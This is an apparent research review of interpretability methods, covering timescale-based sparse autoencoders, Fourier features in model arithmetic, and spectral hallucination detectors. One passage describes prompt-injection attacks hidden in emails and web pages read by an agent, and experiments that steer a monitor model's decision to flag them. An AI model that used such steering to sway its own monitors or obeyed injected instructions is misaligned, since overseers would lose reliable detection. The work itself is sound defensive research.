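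Most features turn out to be fast. The median λ is 0.125 in Pythia-160M and 0.338 in the much larger Pythia-12B. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares the methods at equal dictionary size and training budget:

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 94% | 73% |
| Matryoshka | 92% | 72% |
| Temporal SAE | 93% | 70% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91% | 62% |
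| Persistent SAE | 93% | 73% |

The Persistent SAE has an advantage because about 500 of its states are nonzero at any token. When limited to the 20 largest, it explains 69 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK under the same limit. Temporal Feature Analysis may have scored low partly because it was trained on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues used. Its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE adds 16,384.

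Fast features in the Persistent SAE respond to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Slow features track subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, and they fire more often than fast ones at punctuation and conjunctions. To test how well features track the subject, the researchers joined segments of MMLU questions from five subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject at each token. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. They also smoothed the features of an already trained BatchTopK SAE, using either one λ for all features or a learned λ for each.

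| Features in Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | AUROC, 1% of features | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK smoothed, λ = 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK smoothed, learned λ | 73% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1 percent are the slowest features when λ is learned and are chosen at random otherwise. Joint training concentrates subject information in about 160 features, which smoothing an existing SAE doesn't achieve. But when all features are available, smoothing with a fixed λ, which is a low-pass filter, recovers the subject best. It also lowers reconstruction to 25 percent, or 33 percent after retraining the decoder. That loss could be acceptable for a monitor that only needs to read the topic, but not for an intervention that writes the result back into the model.

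There is no natural cutoff between slow and fast features, so any threshold is a choice. In two-dimensional t-SNE plots of Pythia's states, which place similar points close together, the five subjects formed distinct clusters when only the slowest 1 percent of features were used. The subjects mixed steadily as the share rose to 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, and at 80 percent they looked about as mixed as in BatchTopK. The information is still present when faster features are included, since the probe's AUROC in Gemma rises slightly from 0.80 to 0.83 as it gains access to all features, but it accounts for a smaller share of the features' variation. A behavior with an intermediate timescale would involve features on both sides of the threshold.

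### How much the objective builds in

These methods may find slow features because they are designed to produce them. This is especially a concern for the Temporal SAE, because its contrastive term trains a token's high-level features to match those of its neighbor and not those of tokens from other texts. That objective is close to the later test, which uses the features to identify the question a token came from. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the loss to video, where what counts as slow depends on whether the researcher defines a patch's neighbor as the same spot in the next frame or the adjacent spot in the same frame.

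Training can also lower the contrastive loss without discovering new features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applied the recipe to models that control robots from images and instructions. Adjacent time steps already shared most of their active features, so training could lower the loss just by making the strengths of those features similar. The similarity of neighboring codes reached 0.997, and results were worse than without the contrastive term.

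The predictable code in Temporal Feature Analysis is an average over earlier tokens. Averages change slowly, so the code is bound to resemble the slow half of the spectrum to some degree, which explains part of the result. A plain running average would be an informative baseline.

The Persistent SAE's states are also smooth partly because the update multiplies every change by 1 − λ. The slow features' raw activations are jumpier than those of ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.21 in Pythia and 0.26 in Gemma on the largest-jump measure, compared with 0.13 to 0.15. In a text spliced from four subjects, the states of two tokens were 0.57 more similar when the tokens came from the same subject than when they came from different subjects. The gap was only 0.03 for the same features' raw activations, so the slow topic signal appears only after averaging.

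The activations do contain a range of timescales. When all features in Pythia had to share one λ, training drove it down to 0.04, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor slowness in general. When each feature had its own λ, five different initializations ended with medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Features with a higher λ also persisted longer in the residual stream itself, which the averaging doesn't affect. Ordinary SAEs, which have no temporal term, also have features whose signals last longer in continuous documents than in spliced ones. However, the clean division into a slow semantic group and a fast syntactic group comes largely from the methods and from tests whose subject labels stay constant for long stretches.

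### Removing a slow feature instead of a slow band

A learned feature has both a direction and a timescale, so subtracting it changes less of H than removing a frequency band does. For example, suppose a feature with λ = 0.5 points along the first of two coordinates and fires once with strength 4. Its state over four tokens is 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. The second coordinate holds unrelated content, with values 3, 1, 3, 1.

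| Operation | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| Subtract the feature | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| Remove zero frequency from H | 1.06, 0.06, −0.44, −0.69 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

Subtracting the feature removes its contribution, including the sudden onset, and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. The high-pass filter leaves much of the feature in place and removes the constant part of the unrelated content. The state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the subtraction works during generation.

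In a real dictionary with 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, most features overlap with others, so subtracting one also changes the signal along those others. The Persistent SAE leaves 27 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained, and an unwanted behavior could lie partly in that remainder. A single feature may also capture only part of a behavior, since the researchers found that related slow features fire in groups that follow the topic.

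### Steering and safety tests

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features from their Temporal SAE, mostly topics such as vaccines, court citations and book titles. They increased a feature's strength, decoded the result back into the residual stream, and added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Llama 3.3 70B graded each output from 0 to 3 for presence of the concept and for coherence. They compared the results with steering by topic-matched features from their own Matryoshka SAE and a public one.

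The Temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying coherent than either baseline, across steering strengths from 10 to 15,000. The paper reports this as a curve, without a single effect size. In an example at high strength, the medical feature still produced a plausible case report about a 42-year-old smoker, whereas the Matryoshka feature produced a long string of repeated digits. However, the features were only loosely matched. A feature for "words related to Colorado or colon" was compared with a public SAE's feature for the state of Ohio, and the graders scored each output against its own feature's description. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the public SAE's more specific descriptions may have lowered its scores. The test also covers inducing topics, not suppressing unwanted behavior, and does not address how SAE steering compares with simpler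 methods.

In their safety case study, which did not modify any model, they compared feature activations in the preferred and rejected replies of a dataset that Anthropic built for training harmless assistants. Features for crime and violence were more active in rejected replies, as hoped, but so were features for transition words and legal language. These last features pointed to a length confound, since rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and preferred replies 38. The Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted features for topics such as bicycle components.

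Lubana and colleagues report one intervention, which used lists of words generated by walking at random between the nodes of a nine-node graph. Gemma learns from such a list which words may follow which. They replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. This shifted the next-word predictions as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes when they used the predictable code, and for none with the other codes. They do not report steering an unwanted behavior or testing safety, and they leave systematic interventions to future work.

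The test closest to a practical safety problem concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used records of a Llama 3.3 70B agent doing banking, travel and office tasks, and kept only failed attacks so that a detector couldn't rely on the agent's harmful actions. The monitor was Gemma 2 2B, which processed these records. A probe was trained at the end of the suspicious text. At that point it worked best on fast features and ordinary SAE features, but over the next 350 tokens its accuracy on those fell toward chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

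Stored state alone is unlikely to explain this retention. With λ = 0.918, less than a trillionth of a state remains after 350 tokens, and even with λ = 0.99, only 3 percent remains. The slow features must mostly keep firing, which means Gemma's residual stream still carries information about the injection.

The researchers then asked the monitor whether to flag each record. For each representation, they built a steering vector from the 128 features with the largest probe weights, scaled it to 10 percent of the activation's length, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the question. They measured the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Vectors from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while those from the baseline SAEs had small or negative effects. The slow vector used 128 of the 164 features in its group, whereas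 the fast vector used 128 of 8,192.

This is linear steering applied at one token, with a direction chosen by timescale. It shows that slow features can influence a monitor's verdict, but the steering could not affect the agent's own behavior because the records were already complete.

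## Fourier components in arithmetic, tested by removing them

The most thorough tests of removing frequency components from a model use arithmetic tasks. Frequency here is measured across the values of numbers, not across token positions. Researchers record one coordinate of the activation for the number 0, then for 1, 2 and so on, each from its own prompt, and take the Fourier transform of that sequence. A coordinate that separates even from odd numbers, for example, has a period of 2.

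### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5. To add this way with waves, place each number n on a circle at an angle of n × 36°, so that ten steps make a full turn, and store the cosine and sine of the angle. The angle-addition formulas then give the position of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y.

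The number 7 sits at 252°, with cosine −0.309 and sine −0.951. The number 8 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The formulas give

cosine: (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1

sine: (−0.951)(0.309) + (−0.309)(−0.951) = 0.

The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn past 180° and so the same point on the circle. Since 180° is 5 × 36°, the answer is 5.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is a linear function of the cosine and sine just computed, so a single matrix can produce it. With period 10 alone, the neighbors 4 and 6 score almost as high as 5, but adding shorter periods widens the gap.

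| Candidate | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1 |

All three waves repeat every ten numbers, so they have the same values at 5, 15 and 25. Ordinary addition also needs a slowly varying component that tracks the size of the answer. If a model adds this way, removing the slow component should cause errors of 10, 20 or 100, and removing the fast components should produce answers that are slightly off.

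### A small network with five frequencies

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they trained from scratch on addition modulo 113. The model used five of the 56 possible wave numbers (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 at the right answer and to about −2 at the numbers next to it.

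They computed the network's answer scores for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, applied a Fourier transform over the two inputs, and then deleted chosen frequencies. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five, but fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything except the five, so the other frequencies had only added noise.

That filter needs the scores for every possible problem, so it couldn't run inside a model that is answering one question. A second test, which could, used the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five cosine and sine pairs. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

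Nanda and colleagues also repeated the deletions throughout training. The model came to rely on the five frequencies between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, but its performance on unseen problems stayed poor during that period and jumped only afterwards. The deletions therefore made it possible to detect the mechanism well before test scores improved. This delayed generalization is the "grokking" in the paper's title.

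Later work on small networks supports this account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on modular addition in several synthetic languages. Five Fourier components of the MLP activations, plus the mean, were enough to preserve each model's solution, and performance depended on them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that such components arise in two-layer networks through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favor some components over others.

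### Filtering GPT-2 XL

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7 percent accuracy. The output of each attention or MLP module can be read as a score for every number from 0 to 520. The researchers took the Fourier transform of these scores across the numbers and found strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as low-frequency components in the MLPs.

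Their filter replaces a module's output x with the nearest vector whose scores contain none of the unwanted frequencies. They set the boundary at wave number 50, which has a period of about 10. They call the filters low-pass and high-pass, but each one is steering by projection with many directions at once, so it moves no information between tokens.

| Filtered modules | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
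|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The number of dimensions removed can't explain these results. The high-frequency filter removes more than 400 of the model's 1,600 dimensions and the low-frequency filter removes at most about 100, yet the low-frequency filter did far more damage in the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit.

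The division between attention and the MLPs is less clear in the last row. Removing high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21 points when done only in attention and 2 points when done only in the MLPs, but by 73 points when done in both. The MLPs' high frequencies seem unimportant only when attention's are left in place. Filtering one type of module at a time would therefore lead to underestimating how much the model depends on high frequencies.

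The errors are better evidence than the accuracies, because almost any damage lowers accuracy. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing high frequencies from attention produced only errors smaller than 6. Random damage would be unlikely to preserve the last digit in one case and the approximate size in the other.

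Zhou and colleagues also kept one frequency at a time. With only the period-2 component, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.6 percent of the time. With only the period-520 component, it missed the exact answer about 97 percent of the time, but its answers clustered around the correct one. A GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on addition alone developed no periodic components. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its errors never exceeded 2.

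Every error made by the commercial models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of the same mechanism. This evidence is weak, because a mistake in the tens column of written addition would also produce such an error.

### Numbers on a helix

Zhou and colleagues ran their filters on a model fine-tuned for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without that fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the residual-stream vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 with a straight line plus circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this nine-component shape a generalized helix.

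To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on problems such as 20 + 15, replaced the vector at 20 with the helix's approximation of another number, such as 40, and measured how much the score for the new answer, 55, rose. The average rise was 7.21 with the helix and 8.34 with the true vector. It was 6.13 with an approximation from the nine directions of greatest variance and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

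The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variance on three other tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Number vectors therefore contain structure that the helix does not capture.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that applies the angle-addition formulas. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

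GPT-J's vectors contain a nearly straight number line as well as a circle, but the line is too noisy to separate neighboring numbers. For sums below 100, adding positions along the line gives the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80 percent of the time.

GPT-J's natural mistakes resemble those of the filtered GPT-2 XL. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are exactly 10 too low and 28 percent are exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final scores, which have a strong period-10 component, so the numbers ten above and ten below the answer also score highly. The errors of −10 do not appear to come from failed carrying, since they were no more common on problems that require a carry.

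### Challenges from 2026

A peak in the spectrum doesn't show that a model can use the component. *Convergent Evolution* trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number vectors had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from them. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

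For example, suppose one coordinate has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 for the integers 0 to 7. The period-2 wave has a weight of size 0.5, and a threshold separates odd from even perfectly. Adding a staircase that rises by 1 after every second number gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. The period-2 weight still has size 0.5, but the best threshold classifies only five of the eight numbers correctly.

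Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. They tested separately whether one can decode a quantity, whether its values form a particular shape, whether the shape belongs to this quantity and not to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. Wherever the evidence strongly favored one shape, it was a refinement of the helix, either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (two circles combined). Intervening only on the shape's directions (at most five) had about 61 percent of the effect of intervening on everything the probe had found.

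The third claim usually failed. Kumar and colleagues tested 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. They classed 81 percent of the shapes as inherited from related quantities, and only 46 combinations passed all four tests. Their rule is strict: a shape belongs to a quantity only if the evidence for it grows after the related quantities are removed. Some failures were also inevitable. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two factors' last digits, so its shape can hardly be independent. Still, inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others, so a successful intervention doesn't show which quantity the model was representing.

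The strongest challenge comes from a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for directions in which swapping values between two prompts swaps the answers. Using only the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier components recovered 84 percent of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma. Juan and colleagues suggest that newer multimodal models spread numerical information more widely. Tokenization could also contribute, because Gemma tokenizes numbers digit by digit, while Llama has a single token for every number up to 999. A filter designed for one model may therefore miss most of the mechanism in another.

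### Steering around a circle

Days of the week also lie on a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. If Monday is at 0°, Thursday is at about 154°. The midpoint of a straight line between them is 22 percent of the radius from the center, in a region that represents no particular day. In Fourier terms, following the straight line reduces the amplitude of the period-7 wave and then restores it, while moving along the circle keeps the amplitude constant and shifts the phase.

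In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, which they call teleportation, and sometimes went to unrelated words.

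They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each path deviated from it. Smaller deviations mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Some of this advantage is built in, because both curves pass through averages for the same answers. In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve much more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines, where 1 is a perfect match.

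The two methods differ only between the endpoints, so the path doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to say "Thursday". They can replace the activation with the Thursday average. The improvement for letters and ages, which don't repeat, suggests that following the curve matters more than periodicity.

Periodicity matters for an instruction such as "move every day forward by one". The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the seven steps add up to zero, so a steering vector that averages them would do nothing. A rotation by about 51°, one seventh of the circle, would move each day to the next.

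In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama calculates in base 10 rather than on the weekday circle. To answer "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18 and uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than the calendar's 12. The circle for the answer appears at the final token only from about layer 22. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

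Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of those in that layer's MLP, which fall into groups with different periods. Switching off these 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off the MLP's other neurons lowered it only to 86 percent. Without the two period-2 neurons, probability moved to neighboring answers of the wrong parity, as the rotation account predicts. The researchers could also steer the sum by changing the phase of each wave, but only after enlarging the waves tenfold, presumably because other parts of the activation still carried the original answer.

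### What sycophancy and hallucination lack

All these experiments start from an ordered set of values. Integers are ordered, and decimal notation gives researchers a reason to look for periods of 2, 5 and 10 before they examine a model. Prompts that elicit sycophancy have no natural order, so their spectrum would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

It matters just as much that arithmetic has exact answers. A wrong sum can be off by 3 or by 100, and the sizes of the errors showed what each filter had removed. Factual questions also have right answers, but an error such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital has no numerical size. With sycophancy, people can even disagree about whether a polite reply is sycophantic.

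Researchers could put sycophancy on a scale, for example by varying how confident the user sounds or how often the user objects. Such a scale has two ends and no reason to repeat, so the activations would more likely form a line or a curve than a set of waves. A steering vector or a fitted curve would suit that shape better than a frequency filter. Wurgaft and colleagues name sycophancy and refusal as untested cases, and note that their method relied on knowing in advance how a concept's values are related.

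Token positions do have an order, so a filter over them remains well defined for any behavior. The arithmetic results offer no direct evidence for that kind of filter, because the filters that worked inside the models were projections onto fixed directions, but they do offer a standard of proof. For the model that can correctly compute 18 − 12 but says 5 when the user does, meeting that standard would involve choosing a frequency band on one set of conversations and removing it during generation on another. The model should then stop agreeing that the answer is 5, still subtract correctly when no one offers an opinion, and still agree with a user who says 6. The sycophancy should remain if a different band of equal power is removed instead, or if only the chosen band is kept along the directions being filtered.

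The filter should also change the behavior in a way one could predict beforehand. If the slow band holds a general tendency to defer, removing it should reduce agreement throughout a reply. If the fast band holds the reaction to a particular claim, removing it should mostly affect the sentences that respond to that claim. Following Kumar and colleagues, one would also have to check that the band is specific to sycophancy rather than to a related trait such as politeness or general agreement.

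A filter meant to reduce hallucination should turn false answers into correct ones or admissions of ignorance, and leave correct answers unchanged. Fewer false statements wouldn't be enough to show that it works, since a filter that made the model decline every question would also reduce them.

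## Detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks from spectra

Detection is easier than filtering because a detector reads activations without changing them, so it can't damage the model's answer. If it runs after the answer is complete, it can also use every token at once. Most spectral methods for hallucination are detectors. They measure frequency over layers, on the attention graph, or over token positions. The first two kinds can work without showing anything about how activations vary along the text.

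### A Fourier transform over layers

*LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu et al., 2025) introduced HSAD (Hidden Signal Analysis-based Detection), which measures frequency over layers. At the last token of an answer, HSAD records four vectors in every layer: the attention module's output, the residual stream after adding it, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after adding that. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each of the 4,096 coordinates becomes a signal of 128 numbers. HSAD applies a DFT to each signal, discards the zero-frequency component and keeps only the largest remaining magnitude. A small neural network then uses the 4,096 magnitudes to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

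The researchers tested HSAD on four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as a hallucination if its similarity in meaning to the reference answer, as measured automatically by BLEURT, was too low. The table gives AUROC in percent for HSAD and HaloScope, an earlier detector that learns from unlabeled answers.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, HaloScope → HSAD | Qwen 2.5 7B, HaloScope → HSAD |
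|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 70.6 → 81.5 | 81.3 → 82.5 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 → 86.7 | 73.4 → 92.1 |
| SciQ | 76.1 → 85.5 | 76.6 → 94.7 |
| NQ Open | 62.7 → 80.7 | 65.7 → 88.3 |

HSAD has a large lead almost everywhere except on TruthfulQA with Qwen. According to a longer Chinese-language version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested on 30 percent of each dataset, which for TruthfulQA is about 245 questions. At that sample size, an AUROC near 82 has a standard error of about 3 points, so a lead of 1.2 points is weak evidence that HSAD is better. HaloScope was not always the strongest competitor. On TriviaQA with Llama, a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree beat it with 80.2.

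A bigger problem with the comparison is that HSAD trains on labeled answers, but none of its ten baselines is a supervised probe on ordinary activations, so its lead could come from the labels and not from the Fourier transform. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on labeled answers from the same Llama model, using attention weights and no Fourier transform. It scored 88.9 on TriviaQA, 82.7 on NQ Open and 82.9 on TruthfulQA, slightly above HSAD on all three. The two studies generated and labeled their answers differently, so these small differences don't show which method is better. But the results suggest that a supervised detector can reach this level without analyzing frequencies over layers.

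Li and colleagues tested parts of their method separately, though they present the results only as charts. Reading the activations at the end of the answer worked best of the six positions tested, and performance rose with the number of layers sampled. Performance fell when they replaced the Fourier step with the maximum of each coordinate's signal. But the maximum includes the constant part of the signal, which HSAD removes, so the test changes two things at once. The standard deviation of each signal would be a better control because, like HSAD, it ignores the constant part, but it doesn't use frequency.

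### An oscillation that the sampling creates

HSAD's signal cycles through four kinds of vector, which can produce waves with periods of four and two samples even if nothing changes with depth. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream stays at 10 through all 32 layers because the attention and MLP outputs are zero there. HSAD records

0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, …

This is a constant 5 plus a term that alternates between +5 and −5, so HSAD's feature for the coordinate is 5, half the residual stream's value. (Li and colleagues omit the factor 1/T from the DFT.) If the attention and MLP outputs have different typical values, a wave with a period of four samples also appears.

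The artifact can still dominate in a real residual stream, which changes with depth. If the coordinate rises steadily from 0 to 10 and the updates are small by comparison, the alternation has a weight of about 2.5 and the slowest wave only 0.8. HSAD would then return half the absolute value of the coordinate's average over layers. A plain probe could read this information directly from the hidden states.

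HSAD doesn't record which frequency had the largest weight, so its scores can't show how often this happens. Sampling the residual stream once per layer would remove the artifact. Even then, HSAD's features wouldn't identify a band to filter, because the largest weight may belong to a different frequency in each coordinate and each answer.

### Graph frequency with three tokens

Most other spectral detectors use the attention graph. They usually average a layer's attention matrices over heads to get A, then make the result symmetric:

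W = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

The entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between tokens i and j. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of W, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W.

For a signal x with one value per token, the Dirichlet energy is

xᵀLx = Σ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)², with the sum running over all pairs of tokens.

It is large when strongly linked tokens have different values. For the activation matrix H, one adds up the energies of its d columns.

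The eigenvectors of L take the place of waves, and their eigenvalues take the place of frequencies. The first eigenvector is constant and has eigenvalue 0. The graph Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of eigenvectors, and the squared weight on each one is its energy. Four further measures follow:

- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of energy in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually the upper half.
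- Spectral entropy is −Σ pₘ log pₘ, where pₘ is the share of energy in eigenvector m. It is 0 if one eigenvector holds everything.
- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue. It is close to 0 when the graph nearly splits into separate groups.
- Smoothness is 1 minus the Dirichlet energy divided by its maximum, which is the largest eigenvalue times the sum of squares of the signal.

Take three tokens. The first attends to itself, and the second and third each give 0.8 of their attention to the token before and 0.2 to themselves. The links between neighbors are then 0.4, and the Laplacian has the rows

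(0.4, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4) and (0, −0.4, 0.4).

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4 and 1.2, with eigenvectors proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The signal 4, 1, 4 has energies of 27, 0 and 6 along these eigenvectors. In the table, only the last counts as high-frequency.

| Signal | Dirichlet energy | HFER | Spectral entropy | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
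| 4, 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 4, 1, 4 | 7.2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

These values depend on the attention weights as much as on the signal. If the third token put its attention weight of 0.8 on the first token instead, and the second attended only to itself, the Dirichlet energy of the signal 4, 1, 4 would fall from 7.2 to zero. A detector based on these measures may therefore respond to a change in attention even when the activations stay the same.

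A massive activation at the first token is an extreme case. In the example, the signal 500, 0, 0 has an HFER of 1/6, and replacing the zeros with ordinary values hardly changes it. The ratio then depends almost entirely on how the first token is linked to the others.

### Eigenvalues without a spectrum

Binkowski and colleagues do not make the attention matrix symmetric. Causal attention has zeros above the diagonal, so their Laplacian does too, which makes its eigenvalues equal to its diagonal entries. Each token's entry is the average attention it receives, from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.

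LapEigvals sorts these values for every head in every layer, keeps up to 100 of the largest, compresses the list to 512 numbers, and trains a logistic regression on them. Sorting discards the tokens' positions, and the calculation doesn't use the residual stream. Despite its name, the method therefore measures how attention is distributed and doesn't measure how quickly any signal varies.

Binkowski and colleagues tested the method on three models and six datasets, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were correct. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline uses the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself, which are each token's attention weight on itself.

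| Test dataset | Baseline | LapEigvals | LapEigvals trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.702 |
| HaluEval | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| NQ Open | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.818 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.768 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.522 |

LapEigvals beat the baseline on five of the six datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked well on NQ Open, another collection of short factual questions, but performed close to chance on TruthfulQA. The probe can't run on a model with a different number of layers or heads, because its input length depends on both. All the supervised baselines used attention weights, so the study doesn't show whether LapEigvals can match a probe trained on hidden states.

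### The same error, in opposite directions

Noël has applied graph measures that do use hidden states to several kinds of error. In *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Noël (2025) gave three small models from the GPT-2 family true statements and false ones such as "Two plus two equals seven". Contradictions like this one raised the last layer's HFER from 0.12–0.14 to 0.20–0.22. Statements that were factually wrong but not contradictory left the HFER almost unchanged and slightly raised the Fiedler value.

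In newer models, the Fiedler value instead fell for false statements, from 0.66 to 0.63 in Phi-3-mini, from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama 3.2 1B, and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5 7B. A rule tuned on GPT-2 to flag high values would therefore tend to miss errors in all three models.

Noël also built a detector from the Fiedler value and tested it on 50 true and 30 false statements. It classified 71 of the 80 correctly, compared with 60 for perplexity and 50 for always answering "true". The thresholds differed between subject areas, so there were few examples for setting each one. In the examples Noël describes, the models read the statements rather than generating them, and a model may process a false statement differently when it generates it.

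The HFER, too, can rise in one experiment and fall in another. In *Catching Contamination Before Generation*, Noël (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B a short context, such as that Yara lives in a coastal town, followed by a statement that agreed with or contradicted it. Averaged over layers 2 to 5, the HFER was about 0.52 for supported statements and 0.05 for contradicted ones, whereas contradictions had raised it in the GPT-2 experiments. This may be partly because the two papers calculate different quantities under the same name. The later experiment rescales the Laplacian and analyzes one number per token, such as the length of its vector, instead of the vector itself.

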